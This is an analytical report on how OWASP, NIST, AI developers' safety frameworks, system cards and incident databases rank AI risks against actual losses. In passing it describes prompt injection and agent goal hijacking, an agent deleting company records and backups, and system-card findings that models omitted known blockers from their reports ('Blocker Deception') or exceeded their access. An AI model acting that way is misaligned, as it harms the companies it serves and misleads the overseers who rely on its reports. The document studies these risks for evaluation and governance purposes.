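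The public dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* defines "incident" broadly. It sorts its entries by OWASP's categories but is separate from OWASP's own collection. It accepts real attacks and breaches, published vulnerabilities, attacks that researchers have demonstrated, and red-team findings that others could reproduce. It also accepts one entry for each attack type in garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses, and one for each attack plugin or strategy in promptfoo, a red-teaming tool. Using a count from this dataset to check whether red teams test for the right things would be partly circular, because the count would include some of what they already test for.

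Each entry has fields for the affected product, a written description of the impact, a severity label and a technical score, but none of the listed fields is for money lost or people injured. When two sources describe the same event and disagree about its severity, the software that merges them keeps the higher rating. The dataset also leaves out harms that concern only bias or fairness, unless they involve a security failure. These choices are sensible for finding and fixing flaws, but they make the total a poor guide to damage.

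A vulnerability database can't be used on its own to calculate expected loss because it doesn't record how often attackers exploit each flaw or how much the attacks cost. It counts each flaw once, however often attackers use it. Some databases record whether attackers have ever exploited a flaw, which helps identify the dangerous ones, but they still don't record the cost.

Even striking figures may not measure losses. Help Net Security reports that in March 2026, a version of LiteLLM with a hidden backdoor was available for about three hours on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. LiteLLM connects many agent programs to language models, and people downloaded the bad version nearly 47,000 times. That number measures exposure, but not how many downloads led to stolen data or what the thefts cost.

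Vulnerability records also omit failures in which no product has a flaw. In the hypothetical deletion, the agent used permissions the company had given it, and every program worked as designed. A vendor would have nothing to patch, so a CVE entry would be unlikely. The records can therefore overstate losses by including harmless flaws and understate them by omitting expensive mistakes. They are good evidence that a type of failure exists and that people keep finding it, which is reason enough for OWASP to check the vote against them, but they can't show whether misinformation or prompt injection causes greater losses.

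### OWASP's lists for agents

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The LLM list treats the model as a component inside a program, while the agentic list covers models that choose and carry out actions. The top-ranked agentic risk is "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker changes the agent's goal, often through prompt injection.

The document that sets out OWASP's scoring system, AIVSS, has another list of ten agent risks in a different order. OWASP orders this list by experts' assessment of severity, with misuse of tools first and manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions last. The different order need not be a contradiction, because the scored example of tool misuse also begins with an attacker injecting instructions. The agent then uses its tools to infect internal systems. In the example for the last-placed risk, the attacker slowly steers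 an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. Injection will come near the top if experts rank routes into a system, but if they rank damage, its place will depend on whether it reaches powerful tools.

That is a useful distinction for red teams. An attack success rate for prompt injection treats both examples as the same kind of success.

### How AIVSS scores a flaw

Version 0.8 of the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is written for agents. It builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the computer-security industry has long used to rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. The assessor calculates a CVSS 4.0 base score, then adds to it based on the agent's powers.

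The base score combines how easy the attack is with how much technical damage it does. Ease depends on whether the attacker can work over the internet, how complicated the attack is, whether it requires special conditions, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to do something. For damage, the assessor rates the loss of confidentiality (someone reads data they shouldn't), integrity (someone changes data or behaviour) and availability (the system stops working), first for the attacked system and then for any others the attack reaches.

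Next, the assessor rates the agent on ten factors, giving each 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is partial and 1 if it is fully present. They are:

- acting without human approval
- access to powerful tools
- control through ordinary language
- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictable behaviour
- decisions that are hard to trace
- memory that lasts between sessions
- the ability to take on different identities
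- work with other agents
- the ability to change its own instructions or code

The sum of the ten, *F*, can therefore run from 0 to 10. With *B* for the base score, the agentic risk score is

**A = (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T**

The first term is the maximum score of 10 minus the base score, so the agent's powers can raise the result to 10 but no higher. *T*, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown a working attack, and 0.50 if no attack is known. The default is 0.97 because OWASP argues that attackers can quickly turn a demonstration against an agent into a real attack.

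The final score is

**AIVSS = (B + A) × M**

where *M* is the mitigation factor: 1.00 for weak or missing protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection that someone has tested. Scores from 9.0 are Critical, from 7.0 High, from 4.0 Medium, and below that Low.

One of OWASP's examples concerns a city's water supply. Malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off the water. The base score is only 6.9, or Medium, partly because the attacker needs a trusted machine on the plant's own network. The ten factors add up to 7.5. The agent gets full marks for acting alone and for controlling pumps, for instance, and zero for changing identities. With the default multiplier:

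A = (10 − 6.9) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 2.26

AIVSS = (6.9 + 2.26) × 1.00 = 9.16, which rounds to 9.2, or Critical.

Suppose the plant now requires an engineer to approve every command to the pumps. An assessor who records this only by changing the first factor from 1 to 0 lowers the score to 8.9, just below Critical, even though the engineer might well prevent the whole disaster. An assessor who also counts it as strong protection lowers the score to 5.9. Two careful assessors could therefore differ by three points over the same safeguard.

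The inputs concern different things:

| Input | Mainly about |
|---|---|
| CVSS questions on access, complexity, special conditions, privileges and user action | Ease of attack |
| CVSS questions on confidentiality, integrity and availability | Damage, in technical terms |
| Ten agent factors | A mixture: tools and links to other agents extend the damage, control through ordinary language makes attack easier, and poor traceability makes mistakes harder to investigate |
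| Threat multiplier | How close attackers are to using the flaw |
| Mitigation factor | Protection, against the attack or its effects |

No input measures how many people depend on the system or what they would lose if it failed. The water shut-off gets the highest rating for lost availability, but a crashed web server could get the same rating. CVSS 4.0 can record danger to human safety, but only outside the base score, which is the part AIVSS uses. The ten factors also count equally, so lasting memory adds as much to the score as control over a city's pumps.

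OWASP's ten worked examples suggest that the adjustment for agents also makes it harder to tell which flaws are most urgent. On their base scores, three are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. After the adjustment, seven are Critical and three High. The assistant that gives inaccurate answers goes from 2.1 to 7.1 even though it has no outside tools in the scenario, and an agent that fails to keep proper logs goes from 5.3 to 8.3. All ten examples assume weak protection, and OWASP chose them to illustrate serious risks, so real assessments should vary more. Still, a company that accepts the defaults may rate nearly every flaw as urgent. Strong protection has the reverse effect. It multiplies the score by 0.67, so even a 10 becomes 6.7 and no flaw can rate above Medium.

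OWASP warns that the difference between AIVSS scores of 5 and 6 does not match the difference between 9 and 10 in real-world impact or financial loss, and it tells assessors not to average scores. It also describes the 0.67 floor as provisional. Its contributors agreed on the figure and hope to adjust it once organisations report how well their protections work. AIVSS can help a team decide which flaw to examine first, but nobody has yet calibrated it against losses, so a team has no basis for treating a 9 as three times as costly as a 3.

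One piece of OWASP's advice does bear directly on costly failures. When most of a score comes from the agent's powers rather than the underlying flaw, OWASP favors restricting those powers over patching the flaw. For the invented company, that would mean removing the agent's access to the backups, which would prevent the deletion whatever caused the agent to attempt it.

### How NIST treats likelihood and magnitude

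NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a guide to running a risk programme and contains no ranked list of harms. It organises the work into four functions: Govern (assign responsibilities), Map (identify the context and the risks), Measure (assess them) and Manage (decide what to do about them). Organisations can apply it to hiring software and medical devices as well as chatbots.

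The framework defines risk by likelihood and consequences, much as Perset and Aranda do. In the Map function, NIST asks organisations to document the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact, using evidence such as past uses of similar systems and public incident reports. In the Manage function, it asks them to set priorities by impact, likelihood and available resources. This is close to the reasoning behind expected loss, but NIST prescribes no scale, unit or formula and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

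The framework's examples of harm cover people, organisations and wider systems such as supply chains and the environment. It lists both monetary loss and damage to reputation as harms to an organisation, but does not rank them. A company could therefore follow the framework faithfully and spend most of its testing budget on slurs, provided it had documented a high likelihood and a large impact on its reputation, while another company following it just as closely could test mainly for deleted records.

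The framework also warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in use, and that reliable ways to measure AI risk are lacking. OWASP offers AIVSS scores as one input to the Measure function. An organisation that used the score as the magnitude of harm and multiplied it by likelihood would count ease of attack twice, because the score already combines damage with ease of attack.

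### The twelve risks in NIST's generative AI profile

In July 2024 NIST added a companion document for generative AI, the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1). It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests about 200 actions for managing them.

| NIST's name for the risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
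| Confabulation | False content that the system states confidently |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, hate speech, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the energy and other resources that AI uses |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, unequal performance, and outputs that become too alike |
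| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, emotional attachment and other problems in how people work with AI |
| Information integrity | Disinformation and other content that blurs fact and fiction |
| Information security | Help for hackers, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual abuse imagery, including synthetic images of children and non-consensual images of adults |
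| Value chain and component integration | Poorly checked data, models or software from other suppliers |

NIST lists the twelve categories alphabetically, not by rank, which is why weapons come first. Two categories are mainly about offensive or abusive content, and the bias category overlaps with offensive content when a model produces stereotypes. Both of the first two also cover serious harms. The one that contains hate speech also contains advice on self-harm, which can lead to a death, and the other includes images that harm their victims whether or not they lose money. A tester who reports having covered "dangerous, violent or hateful content" might have tested extensively for suicide-related content or only briefly for insults.

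Neither fraud nor financial loss has its own category, so anyone who wanted to total the money at stake would have to search most of the list. Phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords or money, falls under information security. A faked video of a company's finance director would fit best under information integrity. The misstated refund policy is a confabulation, and a payment to an author whose work a model copied would come under intellectual property.

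The deleted customer records are the hardest to fit into NIST's categories. The agent was not hacked, and its output was not hateful or necessarily false. The closest category is probably human-AI configuration, if the company relied on the agent too much. NIST published the profile before companies widely let language models act on their own, which may explain the gap. OWASP's excessive agency category describes the problem much more directly.

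The NIST profile therefore only weakly supports the critics' complaint about ranking. Offensive content takes up a noticeable part of its twelve-part list and fraud has no heading, so a team that divided its effort equally among the headings would probably test too little for theft. But NIST never suggests dividing effort that way, and under the parent framework, organisations should consider likelihood and magnitude first.

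Evidence about losses has not been the main source of pressure to revise NIST's guidance since then. In July 2025 the White House, in *America's AI Action Plan*, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the risk management framework. Those subjects overlap with three of the profile's twelve risks: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. The instruction reflected a political judgement about which harms belong in federal guidance. Removing the references would not change how often people lose jobs or benefits because of biased or false answers.

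NIST has meanwhile developed guidance closer to OWASP's concerns. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting criminals' AI-enabled attacks. The draft brings AI under NIST's guide for managing computer-security risk, the Cybersecurity Framework, in which theft and disruption are already central.

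## What AI developers' safety frameworks and system cards treat as severe

NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much loss to tolerate, and OWASP's scores cover only technical damage. Developers of the most capable AI models have had to be more specific, because they need a rule for when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish such rules in a safety framework. These frameworks address far larger harms than any that could happen at the invented company.

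### Deaths and dollars

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that "create new risks of severe harm". OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that might lead to harm on that scale: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). The risk must also be plausible, measurable and new, and the harm must be either sudden or impossible to undo. Fraud would probably not qualify even if the total losses were large enough, because criminals committed it long before AI and victims sometimes get their money back.

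The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, used similar figures, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. The company has since rewritten the policy several times, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. Since 2024 the thresholds have mostly described what a model can do. In its history of the changes, Anthropic (2026) mentions a threshold, added in 2025, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another concerns AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Testers can look for these capabilities before anyone suffers harm, but the descriptions don't include how many deaths or how much financial damage might follow.

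The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, also sets its thresholds by ability. Several of them refer to additional expected harm "at severe scale", without giving a number. One of these covers harmful manipulation, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI assigns persuasion to its published rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse, instead of giving it a formal severity threshold.

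California's SB 53 sets a lower bar. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
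- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of the model's developer or user

| Framework or law | Deaths or injuries | Money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's policy, first version | Thousands, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example |
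| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3 | "Severe scale", no figure | "Severe scale", no figure |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

The legal threshold for financial damage, $1 billion, is less than a hundredth of OpenAI's but still very large by ordinary business standards. Reaching it would take 250 deletions like the hypothetical $4 million one, all in a single incident. Even a loss that large might not qualify. Suppose a faulty update made a popular agent delete the records of 300 companies overnight, at a cost of $1.2 billion. If the agent had simply misunderstood its instructions, it would arguably have committed neither a cyberattack nor a theft, and it would be legally unclear whether it had evaded anyone's control.

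The agreement between the companies and the law is weaker evidence than it looks, because legislators partly adopted the developers' way of thinking about danger instead of focusing on catastrophe independently. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside account of the policy, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53 and for European and New York legislation. The companies' definitions and the legal ones also remain separate in places. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

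### What a severity rating measures

AI laboratories rate a model's abilities, whereas an AIVSS score applies to a flaw in a system. OpenAI's two levels are High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open unprecedented new ones. For biological and chemical threats, High means roughly that a model meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training make a known threat.

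That is a form of uplift, but OpenAI measures it against an unusual baseline, the tools available in 2021. A model could reach High even if a rival already offered the same help and releasing the model would add little to what a criminal could do. But the fixed date keeps the standard from loosening each time the industry releases a stronger model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is the company's first to reach Critical for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without a human directing the details. GPT-6.2 Astra and the related GPT-6.2 Sol followed in November. Both are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and GPT-6.2 Astra is also rated High for self-improvement, according to the ratings quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra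 and Sol* (2026).

These ratings rank models by the severity of the harm they could cause and don't estimate expected loss. They don't include how often harm occurs, and a developer can't infer that from a model's ability to exploit many systems. A high rating also leads to stronger safeguards, which should reduce later losses. Ranking by severity is a reasonable way to decide which models need the strongest protection. It is misleading only if someone takes the absence of a High rating as a sign that a model is unlikely to cost its users money.

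The ratings also require a lot of judgement. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage work. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each major system card, thought GPT-6.2 probably did not deserve a Critical rating for biology, but he was not confident.

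Decisions about access show more concretely what a company considers dangerous. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The products are not divided by an agent's ability to empty a company's database, which would be an odd dividing line because the same ability lets the agent maintain the database.

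### What fills a system card

The frameworks specify which abilities would trigger special protection, while system cards show more broadly what developers test. Page counts from a card's contents list give a rough measure of how much space each section gets. In OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, the tests before the section on catastrophic abilities run from page 7 to page 71.

| Subject | Pages | Share of the 64 pages |
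|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content, in text and images | 4 | 6% |
| Safety of users under 18 | 2 | 3% |
| Harmful requests to agents, including fraud | Less than 1 | Less than 2% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) | 2 | 3% |
| Prompt injection | 2 | 3% |
| Health and mental health | 2 | 3% |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 2% |
| The model's own misbehaviour | 23 | 36% |
| Whether people can monitor the model's reasoning | 28 | 44% |

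The count is accurate to about a page for each subject, since headings can fall mid-page and short sections can share a page. It omits chemical, biological and cyber misuse, which OpenAI discusses alongside AI self-improvement from page 71 onwards. In the November card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI moved this material forward to the second section. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that biological capabilities alone fill pages 7 to 22 there. Those 16 pages are four times what the September card gave to disallowed content.

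Page counts are also a poor measure of the time or money spent on testing. A table with a dozen scores may summarise millions of automatically graded replies, while a single interesting failure can take up several pages. Developers probably write most about results that are new or hard to interpret. The 28 pages on monitoring the model's reasoning may reflect how difficult that research is, as well as how much testing OpenAI did.

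OpenAI's tests of disallowed content are more demanding than a search for slurs. The company built them from difficult conversations with real users in which its earlier models had responded badly. In some conversations about self-harm or violence, no single message reveals the danger, so the model has to recognise it from the whole conversation. The tests for teenagers cover sexual content, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods and activities. Several of these can lead to injury or death. Treating all these tests as checks for offensive text would therefore exaggerate the critics' case.

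OpenAI also tried to separate useful answers from useless ones. In one jailbreak test, an automated attacker converses with the model and changes its approach after each reply. Graders score the model's answers by whether they could meaningfully help with the harmful request, which is an improvement on the graders in Wan and colleagues' review that counted any reply short of a refusal as a successful attack. The model passes only if it withholds unsafe help on every attempt, so more attempts make the test harder.

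Anthropic divides its material differently in the Fable 5.2 system card, whose numbering Mowshowitz (2026) follows in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. After describing training, the card covers the tests that the Responsible Scaling Policy requires, including those for biological threats, dangerous autonomy and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). It then covers cybersecurity, followed by safeguards and harmlessness, and then agent safety, which includes subsections on influence campaigns and prompt injection. The card also assesses model welfare, the question of whether the model has interests of its own. This order puts possible catastrophes ahead of harmful content, but a chapter's position is weak evidence of how much work went into the chapter.

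A search of the safety chapters can easily miss a relevant test. Anthropic's earlier *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports results on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business and tries to make money. An agent that orders too much stock or pays the wrong supplier will end with a lower balance, so the benchmark measures costly mistakes in ordinary work, although people usually read it as a test of ability.

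Google's practice has come closest to the division that critics describe. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, its model card covered content safety, tone and unjustified refusals. A separate report under the Frontier Safety Framework covered weapons, cyber-attacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment. Both documents contained little about how often the model might make an expensive accounting mistake.

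### The losses between offence and catastrophe

Critics could argue more carefully that formal severity ratings concentrate on catastrophe and routine tests on disallowed content, so medium-sized losses receive little attention. Nearly all losses that could ruin a person or a small company fall between the $500 that the invented company lost each time its refund policy was misstated and SB 53's $1 billion threshold for property damage.

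The part about severity ratings is well supported. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm excludes almost any loss that a single company could suffer, and Anthropic and Google base theirs on abilities that could lead to mass harm. But the part about routine tests doesn't fit GPT-6 Astra. Its 64-page system card spends 8 pages on disallowed content, teenage safety and jailbreaks combined, and 23 on the model's own misbehaviour. Tests for misbehaviour aren't confined to major releases either. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, includes tests of whether the model respected warnings, obeyed automatic reviews of its actions and avoided deceiving users.

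Some of the 23 pages deal directly with medium-sized losses. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and office environments for unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and attempts to get round controls. These tests are close to what a tester would need to do to provoke the invented deletion. OpenAI found the model significantly less likely to take such actions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The section is about two pages long, half the space given to disallowed content.

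Another five pages describe a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI had given internally to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the tasks were real, the simulation is better evidence about ordinary work than invented attacks would be. The flags also suggest that OpenAI distinguishes mild from serious misbehaviour in testing, even where the Preparedness Framework has no level for it. However, a customer can't work out from the drop in flags how many deletions to expect, or what they would cost. An agent can also do as much damage through an honest mistake as by overstepping its authority, and these tests are mainly designed to catch overstepping.

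In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of misbehaviour, but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. The card has a section on this called "Blocker Deception". Such omissions could be costly in ordinary work. If an agent cannot verify that a backup works and leaves this out of its report, nobody may notice until the company needs the backup. OpenAI treated the result as important enough for the card's opening summary, even though it involves no dangerous knowledge or offensive language.

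Prompt injection also belongs in this middle range, at least when the target is an agent with access to money or files. In OpenAI's internal tests of instructions hidden in outside material, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, about an eighteenth of its earlier level. If an agent met 1,000 independent attacks as difficult as those in the test, the expected number of successful ones would fall from about 38 to about 2. The chance of at least one success would still be

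**1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.88**

or 88 per cent. Most emails and web pages contain no attack, so ordinary use should be much safer than this. The figure also leaves out what a successful attack costs, which a deployer would have to estimate for itself.

The critics find most support in the cards' treatment of fraud. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handles requests to commit fraud more safely when it acts as an agent, but the section on harmful requests to agents takes up less than a page. The fixed set of jailbreak prompts covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, but not fraud. Cybersecurity testing partly overlaps with fraud, since a criminal may break into an email account before impersonating its owner. But many frauds need no break-in, and every message the criminal asks for may look like ordinary business correspondence, so a model that refused all such requests would be useless to accountants.

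Biological testing shows how much more a developer can do about a risk it takes seriously. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October, three weeks before release, including to a version without biological safeguards. With the separate filtering software switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, although the model refused them throughout with the full production safeguards in place. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

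Fraud could receive similar treatment. A bank's investigators could test a model with and without its safeguards, judge whether its help would make a theft easier, and check the repaired version before release. Some of this may happen in private, but the GPT-6 Astra card has far less detail on fraud than Turner found on biology. He describes a test with 21 unpublished laboratory results, one in which the model has to invent methods in computational biology, and one in which it modifies three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

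The refined complaint is therefore about half right. Recent system cards do cover lost data and unauthorised payments, in more realistic settings than the older research did. But they report failure rates without costs, and they give very little space to fraud by users.

### Four events under three systems

The three approaches produce very different answers for the same four events. Two are the slur and the deleted database discussed earlier. In the third, criminals use AI to imitate a finance director on a video call and persuade an employee to transfer $25 million. In the fourth, a chatbot gives a would-be attacker expert help towards a biological weapon that could kill thousands of people.

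OWASP's AIVSS scores flaws, so this example assumes that users obtained both the slur and the weapon advice by tricking the same chatbot. Each gets a base score of 2.1, which OWASP gave to the assistant that was steered into inaccurate answers, and agent factors that add up to 3. With the default threat multiplier and no protection, each scores 2.1 + (7.9 × 0.3 × 0.97) = 4.4, or Medium. For the deletion, the example assumes that an attacker could have triggered it, with a base score of 7.0 and agent factors that add up to 6. It scores 7.0 + (3.0 × 0.6 × 0.97) = 8.7, or High. These inputs are illustrative, and another assessor could choose different ones.

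| Event | OWASP's AIVSS | NIST's closest category | OpenAI's "severe harm" | SB 53's catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slur in a chat | 4.4, Medium | Dangerous, violent or hateful content | No | No |
| A deleted company database, $4 million | 8.7, High | Human-AI configuration | No | No |
| An impersonation fraud, $25 million | No score, as no AI system had a flaw | Information integrity | No | No |
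| Help towards a biological weapon | 4.4, Medium, as a chatbot flaw | CBRN information or capabilities | Yes, if it could kill thousands | Yes, if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 |

AIVSS gives the slur and the weapon the same score because both do equally little technical damage to the chatbot. AI developers' thresholds and the legal thresholds single out only the weapon, so the slur falls in the same class as a $25 million theft.

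The fraud is the least well covered of the four, although it is the largest purely financial loss. It has no OWASP score and falls far below both thresholds. It would take 40 such frauds to reach SB 53's $1 billion and at least 4,000 to reach the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition. Even 40 would not count under SB 53, because they would be separate incidents and people would have directed them.

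## Lists of expected risks compared with counts of incidents

Impersonation fraud, which fits badly into all these severity systems, is one of the most common kinds of event in public records of AI incidents. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared those records with the risks that developers and researchers write down in advance, and concluded that both groups pay too little attention to fraud and manipulation. This conclusion is well supported for developers' written warnings and less so for researchers, and it provides little direct evidence about red-teaming.

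### What developers warn about

Hugging Face is a website where people publish AI models, usually with a description called a model card. In July 2024 it held 461,181 model cards. Rao and colleagues searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias or misuse and found such sections in 64,116, or 14 per cent. About 85 per cent of those sections had no real content, and nearly 53,000 still showed the template's request for details. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract 37,401 mentions of risks from the remaining 9,668 cards. Many developers had copied their warnings from other cards, so removing duplicates left 2,863 distinct risks. These ranged from the vague "makes mistakes" to the specific "biases toward anime female characters".

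The researchers compared all 37,401 mentions with two other collections, using the same seven categories for all three. The MIT Risk Repository lists 967 risks from 43 published frameworks, and the AI Incident Database held 869 incidents in January 2025.

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40%, with the next row | 27% |
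| Failures and limitations of AI systems | 37% | About 40%, with the previous row | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The 40 per cent is the remainder after subtracting the other five categories. Malicious use has the widest gap, relative to its size, between developers' warnings and incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15 per cent of incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns another 7 per cent. Criminals used deepfakes (convincing fake video, audio or images) to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. One warning in the catalog, that a video generator "outputs realistic faces", could apply to such a case, but Rao and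 colleagues consider it too vague to help prevent one.

The researchers' gap is five points, and the sorting method may account for much of it. GPT-4o sorted the incidents, but people had labelled the risks in the repository. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository, it matched those labels 83 per cent of the time. It also put 32 risks under malicious use that people had put elsewhere, equal to about 3 per cent of the repository. If GPT-4o sorted incidents in a similar way, it would inflate the share of incidents under malicious use. This tendency is unlikely to explain much of the developers' 18-point gap, because GPT-4o sorted both sides of that comparison.

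The paper's introduction says that malicious use and misinformation account for the largest share of incidents, but together they make up 35 per cent, while discrimination, toxicity and system failures make up 51 per cent. Developers' two main concerns are therefore also the two largest categories of incident, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper.

The deletion of customer records in the invented example would probably count as a system failure. Developers mention system failures more often than their share of incidents would suggest, but many of the warnings are narrow technical ones, such as trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (roughly, words or pieces of words). A developer can give dozens of such warnings without considering what happens when an agent has access to the backups.

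The 44 per cent combines unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (24 per cent), toxic content (12 per cent) and unequal performance across groups (8 per cent). The 12 per cent is a better measure of attention to offensive text, because the whole category also covers harms such as someone missing out on a job because of a biased hiring model. One passage in the paper puts toxic content at 8 per cent, but the three parts add up to 44 only with the higher figure. The paper's discussion doesn't give toxic content's share of incidents, but it can't be more than the 27 per cent for the whole category.

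### Why warnings are a poor guide to testing

A model card is a notice to users, not a record of tests or a red-team budget. A developer may copy a warning about bias without testing for it, or leave out fraud tests that it ran. Hugging Face hosts about 766,000 models, so most cards must come from individuals and small teams, few of whom have a red team. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards cover tests that a typical Hugging Face card would not.

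The percentages also depend partly on which model cards people copy. There were about 13 mentions for every distinct risk, and a warning on a popular model counts again whenever somebody adapts that model and keeps its card.

The models also differ in kind from the systems involved in the incidents. About 62 per cent of the models on Hugging Face were language models, while the incidents involve every kind of AI, including a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers. The developer of a translation model has little reason to warn about fake videos of celebrities. Some of the gap on fraud may therefore reflect the kinds of model on the site rather than developers' failure to foresee the risk. A fairer test would compare the warnings for video and voice generators with the incidents involving those generators.

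The researchers' column counts entries in published frameworks, so a framework that divides environmental damage into four risks gives it four times the weight of one that lists it once. Rao and colleagues also defend researchers' attention to social and economic harms. These harms take years to develop and seldom make news, so a low share of incidents is not a good reason to stop studying them.

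### Newer counts

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classified 133 incidents reported in the AI Incident Database between 30 May and 17 November 2025. Misuse accounted for 81 of them (61 per cent), unreliable outputs for 36 (27 per cent) and supply-chain problems for seven (5 per cent). The other six categories, which include bias and privacy, accounted for the remaining nine.

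The figures of 22 and 61 per cent do not show that malicious use rose as a share of incidents, because Huwyler's misuse category is broader. It covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and employees' use of unapproved AI tools as well as deepfakes and disinformation. "Unreliable outputs" combines invented facts with unsafe content, so there is no separate figure for offensive text. The paper is also inconsistent about its data, so the percentages are best treated as rough. Its method section describes 133 incidents from 2019 to 2025 and names unreliable outputs and bias as the most common failures.

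The security news site Cybernews also found a great deal of deception. TechRound reports that Cybernews read all 346 entries for 2025 and found 132 cases of fraud (38 per cent), 107 of which used deepfakes. Fake audio, video or images appeared in 179 entries. Only 37 entries (11 per cent) concerned violent or unsafe content. Some of those involved self-harm, including a teenager's suicide, so the share for merely offensive text must be lower still.

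Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) mentions that the database's editors keep adding incidents to past years, which probably explains the difference from Cybernews's 346.

The best breakdown for 2026 comes from the database's own quarterly reviews. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 109 entries added from February to April, and Atherton's later edition sorts the 148 added from May to July. The table merges some headings because they changed slightly between editions.

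| Type of entry | February–April | May–July | Share of all 257 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and consumer fraud | 22 | 27 | 19% |
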